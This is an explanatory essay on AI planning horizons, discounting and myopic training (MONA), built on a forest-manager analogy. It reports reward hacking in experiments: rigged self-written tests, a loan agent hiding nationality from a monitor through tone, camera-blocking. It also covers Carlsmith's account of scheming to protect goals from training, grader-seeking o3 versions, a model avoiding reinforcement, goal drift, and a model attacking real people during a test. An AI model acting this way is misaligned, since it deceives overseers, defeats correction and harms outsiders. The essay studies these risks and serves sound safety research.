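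The researchers tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states each, judging the results at γ = 0.99. Their agents learned from between 5 and 50 short records of experience. The best γ for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of two or three steps instead of 100. In almost every problem, the best γ rose with the amount of data. The researchers found the same pattern in an agent that had an accurate simulator but limited time to search. An intermediate search depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the agent ran more simulations.

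A developer can choose the planning horizon by holding back part of the data and checking which γ does best on it. In the experiments, this method came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. It would help the town less if all its records covered young trees, because the held-back data would also contain no old trees.

According to *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025), shorter plans may have another advantage when an agent sees only part of its surroundings. A manager that can't see disease in the roots has less control over what happens next, so it may lose less by not planning far ahead. If actions have no effect at all on later states, an agent loses nothing by looking only one step ahead.

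All these results assume that the reward is right and the forecasts are wrong, so the planning horizon can grow as more data improves the forecasts. If the reward is wrong, the reason to shorten the horizon is safety. For example, if the town forgot to include clean water in the reward, better forecasts would only make the manager more efficient at sacrificing it.

### Worse first, then safer

Suppose a manager shares the town's values and forecasts well. If the town shortens the manager's planning horizon from a century to ten years, the manager behaves worse, because it now has reason to fell every tree and sell the land's last useful soil in year nine. But if the town shortens the horizon to one minute, the manager has no reason to arrange a sale that pays next week. Somewhere between ten years and one minute, shortening the horizon starts to reduce the harm, because the manager has too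 little time to gain from doing much damage.

The turning point depends on what the system can do. With a horizon of an hour, a manager that needs days to negotiate a sale might be harmless, but one that could empty the town's bank accounts in seconds would not be. For a very capable system, even a horizon of seconds could be too long. A developer who cut a capable system's horizon from a century to a decade as a precaution might therefore make it more dangerous.

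For this reason, some researchers lean towards the shortest possible horizon, a single step. An agent with this horizon is *myopic*, meaning it chooses each action only for its immediate reward. To be useful for managing a forest, it needs an immediate reward that already reflects the distant future.

### How a one-step agent can act like a far-sighted one

Let Q*(s,a) be the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. This total is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

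$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

A far-sighted agent picks the action with the highest Q*. A one-step agent whose immediate reward for each action equals Q*(s,a) also picks the action with the highest Q*, so the two act identically in every state if they break ties the same way. At γ = 0.99 per year, felling the forest now is worth €1 million and waiting thirty years is worth €1.48 million. A one-step manager that gets a reward of 1 for felling and 1.48 for waiting will wait, although it considers only the immediate reward.

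The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose people have given every action in every state a score M(s,a), and a one-step agent picks the highest. Define a reward for a far-sighted agent as:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The far-sighted agent adds the discounted value of its best next action, γ max M(s′,a′), which cancels the subtracted term and leaves M(s,a), so it ranks actions the same way the one-step agent does. If an action scores 5 and the best action after it also scores 5, then at γ = 0.9 the equivalent reward is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5.

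A one-step objective therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted or safe behaviour, because the scores can contain foresight, and it matters where that foresight comes from. If the town calculated its scores by tracing all the consequences of a reward that left out clean water, the one-step manager would sacrifice the water just as a far-sighted one would.

The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own rewards. If it can, a far-sighted agent may spend several steps preparing to do so, because interfering would increase its later rewards. A one-step agent is rewarded for these preparatory steps only if the people scoring it approve of them.

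People could supply the foresight by judging actions directly. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which take whichever action their overseer, the person or system that judges them, would rate most highly. A resident might reject "buy up the neighbouring farms in secret" without working out where it would lead. Each step of a harmful plan would need its own approval, whereas in ordinary training one mistaken reward at the end can reinforce every step leading up to it.

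### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). *Reward hacking* is when an agent scores well by a route its designers didn't want. MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, which takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. An everyday example is blocking a security camera and then stealing.

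They compare three rules for choosing an action. The symbol arg max means "the action that makes this largest". Ordinary reinforcement learning counts the immediate reward and all later rewards up to the end of the episode, at step T:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big] \Big)$$

Myopic training drops the later rewards, which is the same as setting γ to 0:

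$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \; r(s_i,a)$$

MONA keeps the single step but adds a second reward:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \right)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward for what the action achieves, and r^A is the *approval*, the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer gives the approval before anyone knows the outcome. A forest manager who plants oaks might receive an immediate reward of zero but a high approval, because the overseer expects the oaks to be valuable.

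A theorem describes which incentives this removes. In a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, an agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective. In ordinary training, such chains run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they stop at the present step because later rewards don't count towards the present action. The agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a future hack, even one that the overseer would never notice.

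It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look good. MONA doesn't prevent this kind of *single-step* hack, and flattery in a chat assistant's reply is an example. David Lindner, who helped design MONA, describes the usual training of chat assistants on single replies as roughly MONA already, so MONA alone wouldn't have given Maya a more honest answer about her sister.

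### Tests, loans and a camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. Both methods used the same rewards, so any difference came from whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests for a program, and another model scored them for correctness. Then it wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer at first, so that it had room to improve during training.

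After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It got a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

It isn't obvious why MONA helped here, because ten copies of a correct but trivial test should get full marks for correctness. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner about this in an interview. Lindner thought that the scoring model also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and said that the team hadn't tried a reward for correctness alone. The result may therefore depend on an overseer with a slight preference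 for good work. Lindner considers that realistic, since a person would probably find ten identical tests odd. Both agents could also cheat within the second step by writing a program that listed the expected answers. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs.

The second setting concerned hidden information. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

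The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored higher, though the monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't. The ordinary agent was conveying nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with the same figures, it warned that little money was left over.

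In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The penalty may therefore not be why the agent hid the information from the monitor, but the experiment still shows that ordinary training can create a hidden code between two steps.

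The third setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then detect it and end the episode. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. It could get both boxes into the hole by first pushing one in front of the camera. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended, while agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera.

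Besides keeping an agent from discovering a hack, MONA can remove one the agent has already learned. An agent that always blocked the camera stopped doing so when the researchers trained it with MONA.

### When the overseer is often wrong

In the camera setting, the researchers varied the quality of the approval by calculating how valuable each situation was for an agent that behaved as intended, then adding random errors to these values. The larger the errors, the less reliably the one-step agent did its job. Letting it optimise over several steps restored its performance, and even with large errors there was some horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

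An agent that received no approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task. But it blocked the camera less often than agents that received very noisy approval, so very noisy approval can be worse for safety than none.

A longer horizon was safe when the hack was harder. In a version where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could optimise over more steps before it began to cheat. The researchers could measure this because they had designed the hack. A town that doesn't know the shortest way to cheat can only guess how short the manager's horizon must be. An agent could also complete the first part of a hack because that part happens to look useful, and then need only a few more steps to finish it.

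### Approval must not wait for the outcome

In the loan setting, the hidden code came back when the researchers tried to improve the approval by finding out what each summary led to. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision for each summary, then used the result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality, because those summaries produced better-scoring decisions.

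Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and not on what happens when the agent carries it out. They rank six ways of producing it, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
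| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
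| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | Recreates ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The order also conflicts with hindsight feedback, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge. Hindsight feedback can correct a single false reply about a television, but in a longer task it could reward an agent for preparing a hack several steps ahead.

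The ranking is mostly a conjecture. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test it in the camera setting, first checking the original comparison using results the DeepMind team had released. The ordinary agent hacked its reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from stored results, not a new full-length training run.

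The new part of the study replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Heath trained one model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely succeeds at its task has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the camera-blocking back.

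### What a one-step agent can't learn

A MONA agent can do better than its overseer. Suppose an experienced forester judges each action by how well things would go if the forester took over afterwards. The agent picks the action with the best prospects, which can't be worse than the one the forester would have chosen. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that does this at every step performs at least as well as the forester. With perfect approval, which is equivalent to Q*, it performs as well as any agent could.

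Lindner expects this to be enough for strongly superhuman systems in some fields, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. A researcher may recognise an excellent proposal that they would never have thought of. But MONA can't teach an agent a good plan that looks bad to everyone who judges it. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled leading players but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it.

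Filan thinks the example is weaker than it looks. The commentators found the move unusual but didn't dismiss it, and people can often understand an AI's strange opening moves after following the game for about ten moves. Filan proposed testing this directly by training a Go program with MONA, using the judgment of a good amateur, and measuring how much stronger than the amateur it becomes.

How much MONA gives up also depends on how quickly outcomes arrive. Someone using the ordinary method to train an agent to write emails can wait for the replies and reward the emails that worked, whereas a MONA overseer has to predict the replies. For the forest, nobody can wait thirty years for each training example, so either method needs a prediction, and MONA gives up much less. The agent's planning horizon can be one step while the overseer's evaluation horizon is a century, but the overseer then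 has to care about the whole century and forecast it well enough to tell good forestry from bad.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring to MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could mostly detect and correct. But they warned about using a monitor's results as a training reward. For example, a scanner might catch an agent that has learned to make money by sending malicious software. If the agent's developers then trained it with the ordinary method to avoid setting off the scanner, it could learn to compress the software so that the scanner missed it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, since compressing the file wouldn't make the plan look better to the overseer.

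### How much may happen in one step?

MONA protects only against plans that span more than one step, so the designer has to decide how much an agent may do in a single step. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. A research agent might work for an hour, instead of a day, before someone judged its approach. For the forest manager, even sending one message to a contractor could be too much for a single step.

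Developers can also let the agent optimise over a fixed number of steps, M, and count approval only at the end of those steps. Later rewards have no direct influence. Raising M usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to find a hack, but not always. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

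Before Michael Cohen led the proposal to ban long-term planners, he, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter suggested a different way to limit an agent. Their agent may plan freely within an episode, but it spends the episode in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. The episode therefore ends before anything the agent does to the outside world can raise its reward, so it has no reason to seek power there.

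If the forest manager worked in such a room, it could spend the whole episode developing a plan with the operator, even one that needs many steps of reasoning. MONA would let it act in the forest but not plan around its later rewards. Both approaches leave the distant future to human judgment. The agent in the room is rewarded for advice that pleases the operator before the door opens, so it may still gain by misleading the operator. Bad advice can also still do harm once someone acts on it outside.

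### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that far-sighted approval can bring back the problem that one-step training is supposed to solve. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer approves each paragraph according to how good the finished book will be. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest. If the book is heading towards clever pro-AI propaganda, the overseer may find the imagined propaganda persuasive, or may foresee that the book will sell. In either case the overseer approves the first paragraph, and the AI learns a plan that runs through the whole book.

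An overseer who can't imagine the propaganda in enough detail to fall for it may also be unable to judge other plans that depend on details. For example, to approve of a bolt months before a rocket flies, the overseer has to foresee how the bolt will fit. An overseer with enough foresight to teach rocket-building may also be able to imagine propaganda in enough detail to be manipulated by it.

Lindner accepts that manipulating the overseer's forecast could be an optimal policy under MONA, but thinks training is unlikely to find it. Training improves an agent through many small changes, and the first steps of a hack usually look odd to an overseer, who will score them below a plan that makes sense. Filan replies with an admittedly unrealistic story in which small changes do lead to this manipulation. An agent that makes chemicals happens to make a slightly intoxicating one. The overseer imagines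 feeling pleasantly woozy and approving of the result, so approves now. A slightly stronger chemical then earns slightly more approval. Lindner accepts the logic but doubts that such a case is likely.

The danger is greatest when the overseer foresees the high reward but not the bad way the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the preparation for it, and one who sees exactly how it will come about will object. Lindner thinks this partial foresight is rare when a person thinks a plan through, but could easily happen with a prediction market. Filan suggested it could also happen when the agent sets up a company or a program to pursue a goal. For example, the town might approve a contract that pays a forestry firm according to the forest's value in 2056, because the aim is right, without being able to foresee what the firm will do to raise that value.

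Lindner's reply is about what training is likely to teach a model that doesn't yet plan against its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with aims of its own might pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that short episodes designed to produce long-term planning also make goals beyond the episode more likely, so far-sighted approval might even encourage such aims.

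## How training can produce a horizon nobody chose

Suppose the town trains its forest manager in a simulator that resets every five years, with a reward for the forest's value at each reset. One manager could learn to maximise the forest's value in year five, and another to maximise it for as long as the forest exists. The two may behave alike and earn the same reward in training, because the simulator never reaches year six. In the real forest, which continues past year five, only the second manager would sacrifice some of the forest's value in year four to increase its value in year forty.

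The town's choice of γ or episode length determines which outcomes affect the manager's training, but not which outcomes the trained manager will care about, meaning those it will steer towards when it can. The second manager has a *goal beyond the episode*, which is a concern for outcomes later than any that its training rewarded. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares this with human evolution. A few people care about the next trillion years, even though natural selection has been at work for only a few billion and so can't have favoured anyone for caring that far ahead.

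### Two meanings of "episode"

It can be hard to tell even which period training rewards. Designers usually treat a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, as an episode. Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive episode*. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which training actually penalises a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. A consequence counts only if it occurs before an update to the system and influences that update. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode is at most six months, and it may be much shorter. An overseer's forecasts don't lengthen it, so under MONA it stays at one step even if the overseer considers effects a century ahead when approving an action.

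In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. Taking the point earns 1 more that day whether or not yesterday's agent gave. If training rewards an agent only for the present day, the agent should therefore never give.

David Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of choice in 2020. According to Carlsmith, simple policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it earned more reward within the episode, learned to take the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, sometimes learned to give, even though the researchers had set it to ignore later days. In the results Carlsmith reproduces, two of five agents gave almost 90% of the time.

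Suppose an agent gives for ten days, takes for ten days and then repeats the cycle. It receives 0 points on the first giving day and 10 on each of the other nine, an average of 9. It receives 11 points on the first taking day and 1 on each of the other nine, an average of 2. Giving looks far better because the algorithm credits today's action with a gift that yesterday's action produced. A discount factor of zero doesn't prevent this mistake.

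Developers can also lengthen the incentivised episode by choosing among trained agents. If a thousand agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game, an agent that sacrifices early games to play better later has an advantage. Krueger and colleagues found that a method of this type, *population-based training*, also favoured giving. Carlsmith expects such selection to sometimes be weaker than the direct updates to each agent.

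Language models are a less obvious case. The standard design rewards a model for computations that help it predict later word fragments as well as the next one, even if each prediction is counted as a separate episode.

These findings are directly relevant to horizon because they concern the period that training rewards. However, they come from very simple agents and don't show how often the same thing happens when large models are trained. Carlsmith says he is unsure about some of the details and recommends checking each training method by experiment.

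### Goals that outgrow the episode

Suppose the incentivised episode is ten minutes long, and an agent earns reward for each gold coin it collects in that time. Carlsmith describes two ways the agent could still come to care about coins in the next century.

In the first route, the agent happens to learn the longer-term goal. The goal "Solve this maths problem" has no end date, so a system given five minutes may still prefer that someone solves the problem later. To stop caring after five minutes, the system would have to learn an extra restriction, and training favors learning it only when the restriction affects the system's score.

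Pursuing a long-term goal sometimes reduces the reward a system receives during a training episode. If a system spends a five-minute episode writing an open letter urging the world to solve a problem this century, it receives no reward, and training makes such letters less likely. Developers can also create these conflicts deliberately. They could offer the agent fewer coins now in return for more after the episode, and penalise it for accepting. In a forest simulator, they could let the manager plant slow-growing oaks in year four at the expense of its score in year five.

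Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method for systems that don't yet understand they are in training. A system that does understand may refuse the trade for the wrong reason. If it wants coins forever, it might pass the test so that its developers don't change that goal, and then the penalty would never apply.

A system may also learn to measure time in simulated steps, word fragments or mouse clicks, whereas an episode lasts for some stretch of calendar time. Learning to finish every job within 100 clicks limits an assistant's effort without limiting how far ahead it cares. Carlsmith thinks this difference in units makes goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stops at the right calendar time.

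A long horizon could also appear when a system tries to make sense of its own motives. It might begin with a jumble of habits that favour picking up coins, and later conclude that it really wants to get as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have come to care about the distant future through this kind of reflection. But Carlsmith gives this comparison with humans little weight, since many people never reflect in this way and many who do still choose near-term goals. He also worries that AI safety researchers who care about the distant future assume too easily that any rational system would care about it too.

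Experiments support the idea that training can teach an agent a goal its designers didn't intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the example of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents' goals carried over. These results are evidence about what agents pursue in new settings, but they don't establish how far into the future agents pursue it.

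### Could training favour a longer goal?

Carlsmith's second route requires a system that already understands its training. Imagine a science assistant that wants to satisfy its curiosity before the conversation ends. Its curiosity sometimes distracts it from what the user asked, so it scores below the maximum. If it wanted to satisfy its curiosity over the next thousand years instead, it would have a reason to behave perfectly for now, so that training left its curiosity intact. The longer-term goal would then earn more reward, so training might move the system towards it.

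Carlsmith says an AI is *scheming* if it behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In 2023 he considered a goal-directed system that was aware of its situation and somewhat better than people at most things, and that developers had trained with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He estimated a probability of about 25% that such a system would be scheming to a substantial degree.

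But training makes tiny changes and favours only those that improve the score. Extending the assistant's curiosity from one hour to sixty-one minutes gives it no new reason to behave. The score improves only once the horizon reaches a time when the developers can no longer modify the system. Carlsmith compares the problem to taking a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family and trying to make him care chiefly about the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain.

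He doesn't think this rules out the second route. A large model has so many adjustable parts that people have poor intuitions about what small changes can achieve, just as many found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve. The system might also have many drives, one of which already concerns the distant future by accident. Training could strengthen that drive gradually, with each increase raising the score. The long horizon would then have come from the first route, but training would have made it dominant.

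The routes also differ in which goals they make likely. Some long-term goals give a system much more reason to scheme than others. If long-term goals arise by accident, developers can hope that the dangerous ones are rare, but rarity offers less protection if training favours whichever goals lead to scheming.

Carlsmith thinks training on longer episodes raises the risk somewhat. A month-long episode doesn't directly reward a system for caring about the following year, and a system that sacrifices this month's reward for next year's still does worse in training. But a system trained on month-long episodes learns to predict and think about later consequences, and those habits can support a long-term goal.

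Carlsmith has a similar worry about short episodes with far-sighted approval, because an overseer's forecasts are less precise than observed outcomes. An overseer may correctly judge that a plan will make a company successful in three years without seeing that it will also harm outsiders. The overseer would then give the same reward to a system pursuing honest success and one pursuing profit at any cost.

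### Do useful systems need long-term goals?

If systems with short-term goals can do most useful work, developers could avoid much of this risk. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that short-horizon systems may be enough and are easier to train. A developer who trains on ten-minute tasks can see 144 results a day from each copy of a system, but has to wait a year for the first result of a year-long task. They also argued that extra intelligence helps less with long-term strategy than with short-term problems, because the world is so unpredictable. People who set the strategy and use short-horizon systems as tools could therefore keep up with a system that pursues its own long-term goals.

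Carlsmith also thinks that much useful work, including safety research, needs no long-term goals. A system can look for bugs in a program, run a short experiment or draft a paper while caring only about how people will judge that piece of work.

He extends the argument to long projects that people couldn't manage alone. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and has no idea how. An AI proposes one step at a time and cares only about the reward for each proposal. If the person can recognise a good step without being able to invent one, the AI's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the billion. If the AI fools the person, the likely result is a plan that looks good but fails, rather than a plan to take power, because the AI would gain nothing from the latter.

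Carlsmith grants several objections. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people even to check. A short-term planner could be easy to turn into a dangerous long-term one. Developers who train systems directly for long-term goals may outcompete those who don't. The most important objection here is that developers may not be able to produce a system with only short-term goals. Barak and Edelman's case for the usefulness of such systems doesn't address this, because a system trained on ten-minute tasks may still have goals that extend into the next century.

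Ordinary safety training may push in the same direction. A company wants its assistant to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, so it wants the assistant to care about what happens after the conversation ends. But the assistant doesn't necessarily need a long-term goal to refuse. It could follow a rule about the reply itself, such as not writing bomb instructions, which requires no planning horizon. A person may likewise refuse to lie without working out what the lie would lead to.

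Developers have meanwhile found reasons to train models for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The existence of such a model weakens the argument that the cost of training will keep systems to short tasks, but evidence about task length doesn't show what a model cares about.

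### What versions of o3 were seeking

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for *reward-seeking*, acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The *grader* is the process that scores a model's work. A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the two conflict.

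They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. A second copy read documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it:

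| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. The tendency to side with the grader rose there too during training, though more in some sets than in others. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leaders, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

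The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect didn't appear when the method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The difference could lie in the models, their training or how well the models absorbed the invented documents.

The o3 experiment measured what the models sought but didn't estimate their horizon. One model might want a high score on the present task, and another might want as much reward as possible for years. A third might want something else and seek high scores only to stop its developers from changing it. All three would break the promise if they believed that the grader rewarded finishing. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish between seeking reward for its own sake and seeking it as a means to something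 else. Carlsmith's second route would produce a model like the third, so the result is compatible with that route but doesn't show that o3 took it.

Theoretical work on how training spreads such traits has the same limit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every task, while a trick for passing sorting tests earns it only in sorting tasks. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis, because in that model reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

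Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training could favour in this way. These motives may have different horizons. Researchers could apply van der Weij's framework to horizons by treating "cares about outcomes after the episode" as the trait, but they would first need a reliable way to tell which versions of a model have it.

OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked OpenAI to exclude its outputs from training. A model that reasons like this is considering effects beyond the end of its episode. The reasoning alone doesn't show that the model has a lasting goal, since it might equally reflect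 a learned habit of caution.

### Staying on course during a long task

A system can also start a job with the goal its developers intended and lose that goal while doing it. This is called *goal drift*, and it can happen within a single run, with no further training. A manager that drifts may end up with a shorter horizon than the town gave it. Suppose the town tells the manager to protect the old trees, but the weekly accounts keep showing a deficit. After a hundred weeks of selling a few trees to balance the books, the manager's record looks like a timber company's, and a system that tends to continue the patterns in its record will keep selling.

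Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by giving each agent a goal in its instructions and then exposing it to pressure towards competing goals. In the hardest setting, the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. Every model drifted to some extent. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the text became longer, which is why the manager's own sales record could mislead it.

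Those models are now old, and newer agents take on much longer jobs. Good behaviour on short tasks may be weak evidence of how they will behave on long ones, partly because small risks add up. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of abandoning its goal at each action, it has a 98% chance of getting through a 20-action test without doing so, but only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 actions. This assumes that the risk per action stays constant. If drift grows with the length of the text, the longer run would be worse.

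Some behaviour also can't appear in a short task. A single paragraph can't show how a writer would develop a character over a whole novel, and a chatbot that gives sensible advice about forestry has never had to choose between this year's budget and a promise it made two years earlier. Developers can train it to be polite and truthful in every reply without affecting how it would make that choice, because the choice never comes up in training.

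OpenAI met a version of this problem with its long-running model. During internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then turned the incidents into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI concluded that tests are most useful when they match the length of the work a model will do. A company can't run a test that long if the work is managing a forest for thirty years, though it can for a job that takes a week.

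## Testing which horizon a system has

Suppose the town can try out a forest manager for three years before handing over the forest, and has two to choose from. They give each year's income these weights:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the town offers €10,000 in year 1 or €12,000 in year 3, both managers take the €10,000, because 12,000 × 0.8 is only 9,600. They also agree on every other choice whose consequences end by year 3, since both lists of weights give each plan the same total. Likewise, if two systems have the same weights up to some time T, no number of tests whose consequences end by T can tell them apart.

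The town can tell the managers apart by offering each a choice between €10,000 in year 1 and €20,000 in year 4. The €20,000 is worth nothing to Manager A and €14,000 to Manager B, so only B would choose it. The town would learn this on the day of the offer. A short trial can therefore test a long horizon, but only if the manager believes its choice has distant consequences. If Manager B knows the trial is a simulation that ends after year 3, it has no more reason than Manager A to choose the €20,000.

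The town could also assume that the weights follow a smooth curve and extend it past year 3. That assumption would be wrong for Manager A, whose weights drop to zero, as they might after training in a simulator of fixed length. If the town doesn't know what the managers value, it faces the same ambiguity as someone inferring a person's patience from their choices.

### What a system says and what it does

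The easiest way to test a system beyond year 3 is to ask a hypothetical question, such as whether a town should prefer €1 million now or €2 million in 2126. Questions can cover any date, but they measure only the system's stated preferences. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compares models' stated preferences with those revealed in other tasks. It cautions that these are preferences embedded in generated text. Finding them doesn't imply that the models themselves hold preferences.

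A model's answers can also conflict with its actions. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. The incident did not involve discounting, but a forest manager could likewise say that future residents matter and then fell the trees.

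### Twenty-seven questions about money

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one days or months later. The answers give an estimate of k, the steepness of the hyperbolic curve.

| Who answered | k per day | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
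|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $80 |
| People in Kirby's control group | 0.013 | $43 |
| People in treatment for heroin use | 0.025 | $29 |

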